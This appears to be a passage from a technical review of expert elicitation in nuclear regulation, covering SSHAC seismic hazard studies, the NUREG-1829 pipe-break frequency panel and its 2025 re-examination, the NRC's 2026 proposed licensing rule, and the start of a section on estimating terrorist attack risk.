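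The wording of one of Livermore's questions widened the uncertainty in the hazard estimates. Seismologists describe how earthquake numbers fall with size by log₁₀N = a − bm, where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more. Livermore had asked experts for a and b, and for the uncertainty in each, separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert puts a at 3 ± 0.5 and b at 0.9 ± 0.1. The best estimate is then one earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in about 2,000 years. A computer that draws a and b independently can combine the highest a with the lowest b, which gives one in about 126 years. But that combination also implies two earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, eight times the best estimate, and the historical record would contradict it. If a high a always goes with a high b, and a low a with a low b, the range at magnitude 7 is only from one in about 1,300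 years to one in about 3,200.

*Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1994) describes how Livermore revised its estimates. In 1992 and 1993, Livermore interviewed its experts individually, with curves based on past earthquakes available for reference. It asked them for the yearly number of earthquakes at two magnitudes instead of the recurrence parameters a and b. The experts' preferred values hardly changed, but their ranges narrowed a great deal. Livermore also updated the ground-motion estimates. At a ground acceleration of 0.2g, the mean hazard fell by a factor of 5 to 30, depending on the site, and the new earthquake rates alone accounted for a factor of about five.

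Even then, according to the NRC's *Issue 194*, Livermore's estimates were systematically higher than EPRI's at annual probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the range that usually matters most for reactor risk. Livermore's original means were therefore probably more than five times EPRI's at many sites.

### What the committee chose to represent

Some of the sponsors wanted the committee to settle the dispute between the two studies. Its seven members instead recommended a better method, and did not search either study for errors. They judged that hazard studies differed mainly because of procedure, not the underlying science. Livermore's second round of interviews supports this judgement, since new questions cut the hazard estimates several-fold while the experts' views about earthquake rates barely changed.

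A SSHAC study aims to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the interpretations that the informed technical community would reach if it did the study itself. "Informed" here assumes, hypothetically, that everyone in the field had seen the same data and taken part in the same discussions. In *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009) explain that the centre is, loosely, the median of the competing models, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is the span of credible models. NRC's 2018 guidance refers instead to "technically defensible interpretations", which puts less weight on what a community would say and more on what the evidence can support.

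Experts who disagree about the science can still agree on the range of views in their field. Budnitz and colleagues point out that a panel could agree on a single correct model, on one probability distribution for an unknown quantity, on a distribution that fairly represents the panel, or on one that fairly represents the whole field. They thought the last was the easiest to reach and made it their aim. In their trial workshops, ground-motion experts disagreed about which single model they would use, but the weights they assigned across all the models were remarkably similar. Some of that similarity may have come from the discussions themselves, an effect the NUREG-1150 panellists had tried to avoid by keeping their numbers private.

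The committee also wanted to stop a lone expert from controlling the mean. It preferred equal weights, but only for a panel that is a fair sample of the field. Suppose the field has nine specialists, five of whom sit on the panel. Eight of the nine put the yearly frequency of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000, and the ninth, who is on the panel, puts it at 1 in 1,000. Equal weights would give the ninth specialist's view one-fifth of the total, but it deserves one-ninth, its share of the field. This correction lowers the mean from about 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 8,300, which is still 12 times the majority's figure. Because reweighting alone does little, the better safeguard is to make the expert defend the estimate in front of other specialists. The committee saw no point in reducing the weight of an unusually low estimate, because doing so would barely change the mean. This saves effort, but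 it directs most of the scrutiny at experts who think the hazard is high.

### Roles and study levels

The SSHAC process assigns people defined roles because the committee blamed many earlier difficulties on confusion about roles. A proponent expert argues for a particular model. A resource expert knows a particular body of data, such as a geologist who has mapped the faults near a site. An evaluator expert weighs all the credible models, including any of their own. One person may move between these roles during a study but has to keep them separate.

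A technical integrator, either one person or a small team, builds the final distribution and takes intellectual responsibility for it. The committee insisted on this because responsibility in earlier studies had been so diffuse that some experts felt no connection with the results. Unlike reviewers who see only the final report, a participatory peer review panel follows the work from the start and can correct problems along the way. The panel loses some independence because it helps shape the work it judges.

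The committee defined four levels of study. It illustrated the lower three with a bridge in southern Illinois.

| Level | How the work proceeds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The technical integrator relies on published work and experience | The integrator reads earlier hazard studies of the region |
| 2 | The integrator also contacts proponent and resource experts | The integrator asks a geologist for the evidence that large earthquakes strike every 250 to 500 years |
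| 3 | The integrator brings these experts together to debate | Supporters and critics of the geologist's claim meet in workshops |
| 4 | A panel of evaluator experts makes the assessments, and a technical facilitator/integrator leads the panel and combines them | The committee counted the Livermore and EPRI studies as early examples |

The choice of study level depends on how much an issue affects the hazard, how complex and disputed it is, what the regulator and the public expect, and how much money is available. A sponsor can use different levels in one study, such as Level 3 for the disputed prehistoric earthquakes and Level 1 for everything else.

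NRC's guidance for Level 3 and 4 studies calls for three workshops. At the first, participants identify the important issues and the available data. At the second, proponents present and defend rival interpretations. The evaluators then build preliminary models, and analysts run them to see which choices matter most. At the third workshop, the evaluators learn what their models imply for the hazard before finalising them. Such feedback could have exposed the problem with a and b, because an expert who sees that a model predicts eight times too many small earthquakes will know that something is wrong.

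### Logic trees

Evaluators record competing models in a logic tree. Each branch is a rival description of the same world, weighted by how credible the evaluators find it. An event tree looks similar, but its branches are events that may happen.

In an example from Budnitz and colleagues, the evaluators give a weight of 0.4 to an event rate of 0.01 a year and a weight of 0.6 to a rate of 0.001 a year. The mean rate is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0046 a year. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one event is 39% at the first rate and 5% at the second. The weighted average is about 19%, which matches neither view. The committee advised against reporting only the average when uncertainty is large.

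Now suppose the events are earthquakes near a reactor, and a second fork separates two ground-motion models. In this invented example, one model has a weight of 0.3 and predicts that 5% of these earthquakes will shake the plant harder than its design allows. The other has a weight of 0.7 and predicts 0.5%.

| Earthquakes a year | Share exceeding the design | Weight of the path | Yearly frequency of exceeding the design | Contribution to the mean |
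|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 0.12 | 0.0005 | 0.00006 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.28 | 0.00005 | 0.000014 |
| 0.001 | 5% | 0.18 | 0.00005 | 0.000009 |
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 0.42 | 0.000005 | 0.0000021 |

The mean is about 8.5 in 100,000 a year, and 70% of it comes from the first path, which has a weight of only 0.12. If the regulator's limit were 1 in 10,000 a year, the plant's mean would fall within it, although the evaluators give a 12% weight to a frequency five times the limit. Real trees have many more forks. Ten forks with three branches each produce 59,049 paths, and NRC's guidance includes advice on keeping trees from growing too large.

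### Volcanoes at Yucca Mountain

The approach also suits hazards other than earthquakes. In the 1990s, the Department of Energy was studying Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a possible site for burying highly radioactive waste, and needed to estimate the probability that a volcano would disrupt the repository in the next 10,000 years. Ten experts worked on the question for about two and a half years. They compared data from the site with data from similar volcanic areas, built their own models of where and when eruptions might occur, and debated them in workshops and on field trips. Observers from the NRC and federal, state and local oversight groups attended the workshops.

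In 1996, the year the volcanic study ended, NRC issued NUREG-1563, guidance on what it expected from such panels. According to NRC, the staff who wrote it had observed the panel and were in contact with the committee. NUREG-1563 sets out nine components, from defining objectives to documentation, which resemble the steps NRC recommends today. One is a plan for handling disparate views when the analysts combine the judgements.

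The Department of Energy then used the same approach for five questions about the repository's performance, such as how fast the waste containers would corrode and how much water would seep down through the rock. It kept each study to about a year by limiting panels to four or five people and holding the workshops close together. Panels that small are at the lower end of what researchers now recommend.

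### From guidance to regulation

US regulations require an analysis of the uncertainty in a reactor's design earthquake, for instance through a probabilistic seismic hazard analysis. NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.208, issued in 2007, gives recommendations for performing one, and the agency recommends the SSHAC process for developing new models for these analyses. The guidance is not law, and following it does not guarantee that NRC will accept the result, though the agency expects it to speed up reviews.

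NRC has revised the SSHAC guidance twice. The 1997 report concentrated on Level 4 and gave few practical details about the other levels. The 2012 edition (NUREG-2117) drew on workshops that Hanks and colleagues organised and set out the steps for Levels 3 and 4. It also advised against calling SSHAC "expert elicitation", because decision analysts use that term for procedures that emphasise the experts' independence, whereas SSHAC depends on their interaction. NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (NUREG-2213, 2018) is now the edition for new studies. It added guidance on Levels 1 and 2 and on when to update an old study, and it drew on experience in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan. NRC's general elicitation guidance, NUREG-2255, also builds on SSHAC.

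Estimates of the hazard had begun to rise well before the 2012 edition. In 1997, NRC had used 29 eastern sites to set a reference value for new plants, a median chance of 1 in 100,000 a year that shaking would exceed the design earthquake. The median was convenient because Livermore and EPRI had disagreed mostly about the means. NRC's *Issue 199* reports that by 2004, preliminary work by the US Geological Survey had raised the figure for those sites to 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because of new ground-motion models. In 2010, NRC staff estimated that no eastern plant had more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of core damage from earthquakes. They concluded that the plants were safe but that the issue needed more work.

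In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. A year later, the NRC formally told every US nuclear plant to re-evaluate its earthquake hazard with current methods. In *Seismic Hazard Evaluations for U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, Munson, Ake and colleagues (2021) describe how the plants' owners used Level 3 studies of earthquake sources and ground motion to calculate new hazard curves, then compared the resulting shaking with each plant's design earthquake. Where the new estimate was higher, the NRC required further checks that depended on how the two differed. The table shows how many of the 61 sites had to do each check. A site could appear in several rows.

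| Follow-up | Sites |
|---|---|
| Full seismic risk assessment | 18 |
| Early check of key equipment that protects the reactor core | 34 |
| Check limited to rapid (high-frequency) shaking | 34 |
| Check limited to slow (low-frequency) shaking | 1 |
| Check of the spent fuel pool, lower hazard | 30 |
| Check of the spent fuel pool, higher hazard | 8 |

Rapid shaking damages buildings less than slow shaking does, but it can disturb sensitive parts such as electrical relays. After the early equipment checks, fifteen plants had to make modifications, and all did. Three others, Pilgrim, Indian Point and Palisades, deferred their full risk assessments because they were due to close. NRC reviewed the completed assessments and concluded that they required no further regulatory decisions.

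The elicited models mainly determined which plants needed a closer look. Engineers then inspected the equipment at those plants and decided what to fix. An error in a hazard curve could still have mattered, because a plant whose estimated shaking was below its design level needed no further evaluation.

### Cost, weights and later surprises

In 1997, the committee expected the most important studies to cost a million dollars or more, and the volcanic panel shows how long they can take. Sponsors can share the cost of a regional study that supplies the earthquake sources for dozens of plants, and each plant can then add a cheaper Level 2 study of its own ground. NRC has also put most of its recent effort into Level 3, which does not need a separate panel of evaluators. The expense is easier to justify for a group of reactors than for a single bridge or dam, for which the committee thought a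 modest study could be adequate.

A more technical objection to logic trees is that the calculation treats the weights as probabilities that sum to 1, as if exactly one of the models were true. But ground-motion models are all approximations. Several may rest on the same data, and the truth may lie outside all of them. A weight of 0.3 can then only mean that a model deserves that much influence on the answer, and it is harder to say what the resulting "85% quantile" of the hazard means. The committee partly anticipated this. It suggested that the weights might reflect how accurately each model forecasts, and it let panels describe the community's view less rigidly if their members found fixed weights artificial. Analysts still need numbers for the hazard calculation, so the practical defence is to show how much the result changes when the weights change. If a reasonable change in the weights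 moves a plant across a limit, the regulator should not base its decision on them.

Hanks and colleagues point out that the guidelines provide no metric for judging whether a study has captured the centre, body and range. The committee's own criterion for success was that separate groups using its method should get results that overlap within their uncertainty bands. That is a weak test when the bands are wide, because two studies can overlap and still imply different designs. Supporters can reply that peer review and full documentation let outsiders see why a panel chose its models, which the Livermore questionnaires did not allow. These make a study easier to defend, but they don't show that its hazard curve is correct.

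A panel may also miss what scientists find out later. When Livermore tried out the committee's method at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee in 1998, it estimated the shaking with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance at 0.45g, up from 0.28g in its revised study five years earlier. NRC attributes the increase mainly to an earthquake zone in eastern Tennessee that the earlier study had not included. In a rough calculation, the plant's frequency of core damage from earthquakes rose from 1 in 100,000 a year to 4 in 100,000, or to about 2 in 100,000 after allowing for the type of shaking that had increased. At the other trial site, Vogtle in Georgia, the estimated hazard fell slightly.

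The lower Watts Bar figure came from the older procedure, so the comparison favours SSHAC. The same thing could still happen to a SSHAC study, because a panel can only weigh models that somebody has proposed. The committee expected results to hold for five to ten years, or until significant new information appeared. The Department of Energy updated the Yucca Mountain volcanic study after twelve years. NRC staff now use the hazard curves that Munson and colleagues compiled as a benchmark for new data and models.

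## From a panel's estimates to a reactor rule: pipe breaks

Elicited estimates of earthquake hazard helped the NRC decide which plants needed a closer look. For pipe breaks, the agency wanted to write a panel's estimates into a regulation. It began the work in 2002 and had not finished by late 2026.

### Why the size of the assumed break matters

In a loss-of-coolant accident, the fuel overheats unless emergency pumps replace the escaping water fast enough. US regulations require a plant's owner to show that the pumps could cope with breaks of any size, up to the largest pipe breaking completely in two and water pouring out of both ends. In many plants that pipe is about 30 inches (76 cm) across. Regulators chose this upper limit in the early years of commercial nuclear power, when they had almost no operating experience. They reasoned that a plant able to survive such a break could survive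 any realistic pipe failure (Weaver, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *Reassessing Double-Ended Guillotine Break Requirements*).

The assumption is expensive because it determines the capacity of the emergency pumps, the strength of the containment building and the supports that stop a severed pipe from whipping. Weaver and colleagues, writing for the US Department of Energy, put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars per reactor over its lifetime. The assumption can also limit a reactor's power, because fuel that runs hotter leaves less margin in an accident.

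The same problem affects new fuel. Owners want to use uranium enriched to more than 5% uranium-235, which can stay in the reactor longer. But pellets that have spent a long time in a reactor can crumble when they heat up suddenly. In a large break, the metal tubes around them may swell and burst, spilling fragments into the cooling water. Owners who must assume a break in the largest pipe have to account for those fragments.

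For breaks up to a "transition break size", owners would keep using today's strict methods. Larger breaks would count as beyond-design-basis accidents. Owners would still have to analyse whether the core stays cool in these accidents, but with best-estimate models and realistic assumptions.

### The panel and its questions

The NRC's commissioners told their staff in 2003 to develop such a rule, and in 2004 to take the break frequencies from an expert elicitation, supported by historical data and fracture mechanics, the study of how cracks grow in materials. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2004), a letter from the agency's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), records the commissioners' suggestion that the transition could be the break size with a mean frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

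The elicitation was already under way, and NRC published the results in April 2008 as NUREG-1829, *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*. According to Greene's *Public Workshop on “Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process”* (2005), the minutes of a public meeting, earlier studies had relied on operating history alone. No commercial water-cooled reactor had ever had a large break, and pipes can fail in too many ways for a single model to cover.

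After a trial run in spring 2002, the project team recruited a panel of twelve specialists. The team then prepared base cases, which are precisely defined pipes with calculated break frequencies. One was the 30-inch pipe that carries hot water out of a pressurized-water reactor. Two people calculated the frequencies from records of cracks and leaks, and two others used computer models of crack growth. In interviews between August and November 2003, each expert judged how much more or less often other pipes would break than the base cases. Engineers find such comparisons easier than directly estimating a frequency such as one in ten million. But an error in a base case can affect every answer based on it.

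The experts covered six break sizes, with leaks from 100 to 500,000 gallons a minute, and three periods: after 25, 40 and 60 years of operation. They treated the two main American reactor designs separately. A pressurized-water reactor keeps its cooling water liquid and makes steam in a second circuit, while a boiling-water reactor makes steam in the reactor.

The panel's estimates covered pipe breaks caused by ageing under normal operation and expected disturbances, but not those caused by earthquakes, dropped heavy loads or rare pressure surges called water hammer. Greene records that the panel also ignored increases in reactor power, because its members lacked a technical basis for judging them. The team asked about earthquakes but did not analyse the answers, because only a few experts responded and they interpreted the questions inconsistently.

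### Correcting and combining the answers

NRC adjusted the answers for overconfidence by widening ranges whose error factors, the ratio of the 95% quantile to the median, were small compared with the rest of the panel's. Widening a range also raises the mean. For a log-normal distribution, increasing the error factor from 10 to 30 moves the mean from about 2.7 to 8.5 times the median. Comparing experts with each other can identify one who is more confident than the rest, but not overconfidence shared by the whole panel. Seed questions might have revealed shared overconfidence, but there were no large breaks to ask about.

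The table shows the corrected estimates after 25 years of operation, combined by geometric mean. Each frequency is the number of breaks of at least that size expected in a million reactor-years.

| Leak rate (gallons a minute) | Pressurized-water: hole (inches) | Mean | 95% quantile | Boiling-water: hole (inches) | Mean | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 7,300 | 23,000 | 0.5 | 650 | 2,300 |
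| 1,500 | 1.6 | 640 | 2,400 | 1.9 | 130 | 480 |
| 5,000 | 3 | 16 | 61 | 3.25 | 29 | 110 |
| 25,000 | 7 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 7 | 7.3 | 29 |
| 100,000 | 14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 18 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| 500,000 | 31 | 0.029 | 0.081 | 41 | 0.006 | 0.018 |

The figure for the smallest pressurized-water category is so high partly because it includes ruptures of the thin tubes in the steam generators. The median for a 14-inch break in a pressurized-water reactor was 0.012 per million reactor-years, about a seventeenth of the mean. Most of the mean therefore comes from the possibility that large breaks are much more common than the experts' central estimate suggests. The panel also expected larger breaks in these reactors to become more than twice as frequent between 25 and 40 years of operation.

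The figures depend on the geometric mean, which the team chose so that a single very high or very low answer would not dominate. NRC tested how the results changed with the shape of the distributions, the correlation between answers, the overconfidence correction and the pooling method, and found that the pooling method mattered most. It tried two alternatives to the geometric mean, the arithmetic mean of each quantile and the linear pool of whole distributions, which NRC calls a mixture distribution. Both produced significantly higher means and 95% quantiles.

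The more the experts disagree, the further the arithmetic mean of their estimates rises above the geometric mean. If the experts' means follow a log-normal distribution, with 90% of them within a factor of 10 of the median, a large panel's arithmetic mean is about 2.7 times its geometric mean. With a factor of 100, the ratio is about 50. Experts have the least evidence to agree on for the rarest breaks, which are the ones the rule is about, so the choice of averaging method matters most there.

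NRC defended the geometric mean by saying that its results were close to the medians of the panel's estimates. The results also agreed with operating experience and earlier studies, except where the experts had specific concerns about ageing. But operating experience is a real test only of the estimates for small leaks. NRC did not recommend one set of estimates for all uses, and told analysts to consider their purpose before choosing a set.

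### The advisory committee's objections

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had seen a draft in 2004 and wanted the staff to revise it before asking for public comment. One of its objections was that the panel had estimated averages for the whole fleet. Several experts thought that a poor safety culture at one plant could make breaks there ten or more times as likely, and the combined distribution did not fully reflect such differences.

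The committee also found that the experts had not all converted leak rates into pipe sizes in the same way. When a pipe breaks completely, water escapes from both ends, so the opening has twice the pipe's cross-sectional area. Some experts had allowed for this and others had not. Doubling the area is equivalent to making a single hole 1.41 times as wide. Between 7 and 14 inches, the mean frequency for pressurized-water reactors falls by a factor of eight, so this misunderstanding could change an expert's answer by a factor of nearly three. The committee wanted the analysts to put all the answers on the same basis.

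ACRS objected on statistical grounds that the team had averaged the experts' quantiles one by one, whereas NUREG-1150 and the large earthquake studies had averaged whole probability distributions. It also complained that the draft presented a baseline and many variations without saying which one the analysts believed. This put an "extraordinary burden" on users, most of whom know little about elicitation. ACRS wanted the analysts to produce one distribution representing what the expert community knew and to take responsibility for it, as a SSHAC integrator does.

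At the public workshop in November 2005, the staff replied that they could not responsibly recommend an estimate without knowing how someone would use it, and that the field had no standard way of analysing elicited answers. They also said that pooling had drawn more comments than anything else in the study.

The staff had a point, since a cautious regulator and an engineer ranking repairs may reasonably want different summaries. But a risk model needs one distribution for each input, and an analyst who gets no advice will probably take the one in the summary table. The 2025 re-examination of the study did much the same, starting from the geometric mean of the experts' answers. The final report added the mixture results the committee had asked about, but still did not identify which set the analysts believed.

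### Choosing the transition break size

The commissioners' criterion of 10 breaks in a million reactor-years corresponds, by interpolation between the table's rows, to a hole about 3.5 inches across in a pressurized-water reactor and about 6 inches in a boiling-water reactor. The staff chose much larger sizes for the rule that NRC proposed in 2005. For pressurized-water reactors, the transition size was the inside diameter of the largest pipe attached to the main cooling loop, usually 12 to 14 inches. For boiling-water reactors, it was that of the larger of two pipes inside the containment, about 20 inches.

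The staff had several reasons for going higher. NRC reports that they considered all the sensitivity studies, not just the summary estimates, and the panel had left out earthquakes and other causes. The layout of the pipes also mattered, because a 14-inch opening is more likely to come from the complete break of a 14-inch pipe than from a hole of the same size in a 30-inch one. The only pipes larger than the largest attached pipe are the thick ones of the main loop.

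This made the rule less dependent on the pooling method, especially for pressurized-water reactors. At 14 inches, the geometric mean for pressurized-water reactors is 0.2 in a million, one-fiftieth of the criterion. At 18 inches, the geometric mean for boiling-water reactors is 1.5 in a million, about one-seventh of the criterion. If another pooling method raised both means tenfold, the break size for pressurized-water reactors would still meet the criterion, but the size for boiling-water reactors probably would not.

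Larry Hochreiter, a nuclear engineer at Pennsylvania State University, criticised the proposal and sent NRC his own frequency estimates. The agency replied that his estimates did not invalidate its approach. At the workshop, a member of the public worried that earthquakes might contribute more to the risk than everything the panel had considered, and that this could derail the rule. NRC studied earthquakes separately and published the results as NUREG-1903 in February 2008.

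The NRC issued a revised proposal in 2009, and its staff sent the commissioners a draft final rule in December 2010. The Fukushima Daiichi accident happened three months later. The staff withdrew the draft in 2012, while the agency was reconsidering how it regulates severe accidents. The NRC formally dropped the rulemaking in 2016. The panel's estimates remained in use, for example in plants' risk assessments.

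### The 2025 re-examination

The push for more highly enriched fuel revived interest in the transition break size. The NRC wanted to know whether it still made sense, and commissioned engineering contractors to review the 2008 frequencies. In *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates*, Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues (2025) addressed the question in two ways.

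The analysts first reran the most important base cases with xLPR, a program that simulates how cracks start, grow, leak and break a pipe. Each run draws different values for uncertain inputs, such as the stresses left in a weld, and the analysts count how many runs end in a break.

| Pipe | What the simulations produced |
|---|---|
| 30-inch main pipe, pressurized-water reactor | No break of any size |
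| 10-inch branch pipe (surge line), pressurized-water reactor | A small break at about 35 years, and medium and large breaks at about 75 years, in a few runs |
| 28-inch recirculation pipe, boiling-water reactor | Small breaks in a few runs |
| 12-inch recirculation pipe, boiling-water reactor | Breaks of every size category in a few runs |

For the 30-inch pipe, the team also tried a pessimistic pattern of weld stresses, based on a weld at the Virgil C. Summer plant in South Carolina that leaked in 2000. The pipe still never broke, so they could calculate only an upper bound on the break frequency. All the results lay within or below the range of the original base cases.

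This only partly supports the old figures. The team compared its results with the base cases the panel started from, not with the totals the panel reached, which also covered other pipes and parts such as the reactor vessel. The base cases came from four people using different methods, and the wider their results spread, the easier it is for a new estimate to fall among them.

The second approach used operating records to update an earlier estimate of how often precursors, meaning cracks and leaks in the relevant welds, occur. The team started with the frequency from 1970 to 2004, updated it with records from 2005 to mid-2024, and multiplied it by the probability that a precursor leads to a break. The resulting break frequencies were at least ten times lower than the 2008 estimates for the three largest size categories. Sallaberry and colleagues attribute the drop to better water chemistry,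 more inspections, more resistant metals and treatments that reduce the stress in welds.

The fall in cracks and leaks is good evidence that these measures have worked. It also runs against the panel's expectation that larger breaks in pressurized-water reactors would become more frequent with age. But it says little about how often a crack turns into a large break, because no large break has happened. For that step the team went back to the 2008 panel. They took the geometric mean of the experts' break frequencies and divided its median by the median precursor rate before 2005:

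probability of a break, given a precursor = panel's break frequency ÷ old precursor rate

new break frequency = new precursor rate × probability of a break, given a precursor

Putting the first line into the second gives:

new break frequency = panel's break frequency × (new precursor rate ÷ old precursor rate)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the panel put the frequency of a large break at 2 in 10 million reactor-years, and that precursors used to appear once in 1,000 reactor-years. One precursor in 5,000 would then lead to a large break. If precursors now appear once in 10,000 reactor-years, the new frequency is 2 in 100 million. But if the panel's figure was 100 times too low, the new figure is too. The operating records can show that the frequency has fallen since 2004, but the new figure is not an independent check on the panel's estimate.

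The ratio may also have changed. The remaining cracks could be less dangerous because operators find them sooner, or more dangerous because they come from a process that inspectors are not looking for. Bengt Lydell, a member of the team, had calculated base cases for the original study, and the team benchmarked its method against his earlier results. That makes the two studies easier to compare but less independent.

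### Support from industry and a national laboratory

EPRI ran its own fracture calculations for pressurized-water reactors to argue that a break in the main loop is so unlikely that plants need not design for crumbling fuel in such an accident. NRC's *Safety Evaluation for a Topical Report* (2026), which the staff completed in April, reports EPRI's conclusion that its break frequencies were similar in order of magnitude to the panel's.

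EPRI estimated the yearly frequency of ruptures by dividing the share of simulated pipes that ruptured within 80 years by 80. If one simulated pipe in 10,000 ruptured, the frequency would be 1.25 in a million a year. NRC's staff considered this method conservative and accepted the calculations for the main loop, but only for this purpose. EPRI used the same program as Sallaberry and colleagues, so any fault in the program would affect both.

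The low frequencies depend heavily on operators noticing leaks. When the analysts assumed that operators would act on a leak of one gallon a minute, none of the basic simulations ended in a rupture. The calculations for the main loop also covered only one kind of damage, cracking caused by stress and hot water together, because the staff knew of no other process currently damaging those pipes.

Weaver and colleagues went further than EPRI. They counted more than 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide without the complete, sudden pipe break that the regulations assume, although that record alone cannot establish a frequency as low as the panel's estimate. They recommended removing this break from the design basis through a formal rule rather than exemptions for individual plants.

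They also described a 1986 accident at the Surry plant in Virginia, where an 18-inch pipe ruptured and killed four workers. Flowing water had thinned the pipe's wall from half an inch to as little as a twentieth of an inch. The pipe carried feedwater outside the reactor's cooling circuit, so the rupture does not count as a loss-of-coolant accident, but it shows that a large pipe at a nuclear plant can fail suddenly when damage goes unnoticed.

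### The second attempt at a rule

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed NRC to overhaul its regulations and focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The agency first considered a more limited change. NRC's *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2025), a November notice, describes how staff could accept engineering arguments that the design basis need not include pipe breaks at certain locations. NRC already accepted such arguments for the mechanical effects of a break, such as a whipping pipe, but generally not for emergency cooling. The guidance was partly for new designs with fewer openings in the reactor vessel and more water above the core.

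The broader change came on 1 July 2026, in a proposed rule that covers everything from construction permits to emergency planning. The rule is 553 pages long, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* estimates that the package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting. The part on fuel enriched above 5% revived the transition break size. Owners could choose whether to use the new section, 10 CFR 50.46a, which has the same number as the one NRC abandoned in 2016.

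An owner who wants to use the new section would first have to show that the panel's assumptions hold at the plant, because the frequency analyses behind the rule "were not bounding", according to NRC's draft guide DG-1428, *Plant-Specific Applicability of the Transition Break Size* (2026). The analyses described typical plants, and some plants could be worse. Under the guide, owners would show that they manage ageing, can detect leaks and inspect a sample of welds for new kinds of damage. They would also have to consider how earthquakes might affect their pipes. Owners could save effort by citing programmes that NRC has already approved.

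This addresses much of the advisory committee's 2004 complaint about differences between plants, but not all of it, because none of the guide's headings concerns safety culture.

The rule also creates a problem that the panel could not have considered. The experts assumed that plants would keep running much as they did in 2003, but owners want the smaller break size partly so that they can change how their plants run, for instance by raising power. NRC therefore requires owners to show that the break size still applies whenever they make a change under the new rule. This safeguard is sensible, but its value depends on whether engineers can tell how a change affects a frequency that no one has observed, and the panel had felt unable to judge this for power increases.

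### Frequency thresholds for every kind of accident

The same package includes a second draft guide, DG-1454, which would sort all accidents by how often the event that starts them occurs. ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the advisory committee's letter of 24 July, sets out the limits:

| Frequency of the starting event, per reactor-year | Treatment |
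|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 or more | Design-basis event, with traditional conservative analysis |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 | Beyond-design-basis event, with realistic analysis |
| Below 1 in a million | Not credible, so no analysis unless another regulation requires it |

The NRC would compare these limits with the upper 95% bound on the frequency, not the mean. This is more cautious, but it also makes the result depend more on the pooling method, because the 95% quantile is one of the figures that the other methods raised significantly.

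Some of the panel's estimates are close to the guide's limits. After 25 years of operation, the 95% quantile for a 14-inch break in a pressurized-water reactor is 0.58 in a million, so the break is not credible under the guide. After 40 years it is about 1.4 in a million, which makes the break credible. The estimate for a 3-inch break rises from 61 in a million to about 140, which moves it from beyond the design basis to inside it. The average US reactor is more than 41 years old, so the 40-year estimates seem to be the relevant ones, unless one accepts the lower figures in the 2025 re-examination. In practice, the separate regulations on emergency cooling would still decide which pipe breaks owners must analyse. But for a starting event without its own regulation, a change of pooling method or operating period could decide whether anyone analyses it.

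The advisory committee considered the approach viable and supported the package in broad terms. It suggested adding criteria for the consequences of accidents, since risk depends on both frequency and consequences. It also pointed out that an existing NRC-accepted method for new reactor designs applies different cut-offs to whole accident sequences, whereas DG-1454 covers only the event that starts them. The committee warned that the breadth and speed of the changes could leave contradictions in the rules, and that removing detailed requirements could create new safety vulnerabilities. It had already commented on the enriched-fuel proposal in a February 2025 letter.

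In February, NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) scheduled the final rule for publication on 23 November 2026, exactly 18 months after the executive order. The proposed rule came out about ten weeks behind that schedule. On 28 October, gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that NRC had completed its first major change to the reactor regulations under the order, a different rule on reusing government test data. By early December there was no sign that NRC had issued the final version of the larger rule, so owners still had to design for the complete break of the largest pipe.

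The NRC had meanwhile narrowed the advisory committee's role. *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports the agency's 12 November announcement that the committee would focus on safety-significant issues such as "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The committee's chairman said the rule reflected its mission. It is less clear whether a future panel's pooling method would count as safety-significant, although in 2004 the committee pressed the NRC's analysts to say which of their estimates they believed.

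## Estimating deliberate attacks, including those aided by AI

Attackers may respond to stronger defences at one site by picking another, waiting, or trying a different method, whereas strengthening a reactor does not change how often earthquakes strike nearby. An expert's estimate of the probability of an attack therefore holds only for the defences the expert had in mind, and it may become wrong if a government moves its defences in response.

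Congress created the US Department of Homeland Security in 2002, after the attacks of September 2001. The department had to divide money among ports, power plants, water systems and cities, though terrorists had attacked hardly any of them before.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The department described risk with three terms:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that somebody attempts a given attack on a given target within some period, usually a year. Vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the expected loss if it does. Multiplying the three gives an expected yearly loss. The formula works like a short event tree that starts with the attempt.

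Intelligence analysts judged the threat from what they knew of a group's aims and abilities, engineers and site operators judged vulnerability, and estimates of consequences combined calculation and judgement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2008 that the Department of Homeland Security's method for allocating grants gave every state and city the same vulnerability score of 1.0, so vulnerability had no effect on who got the money.

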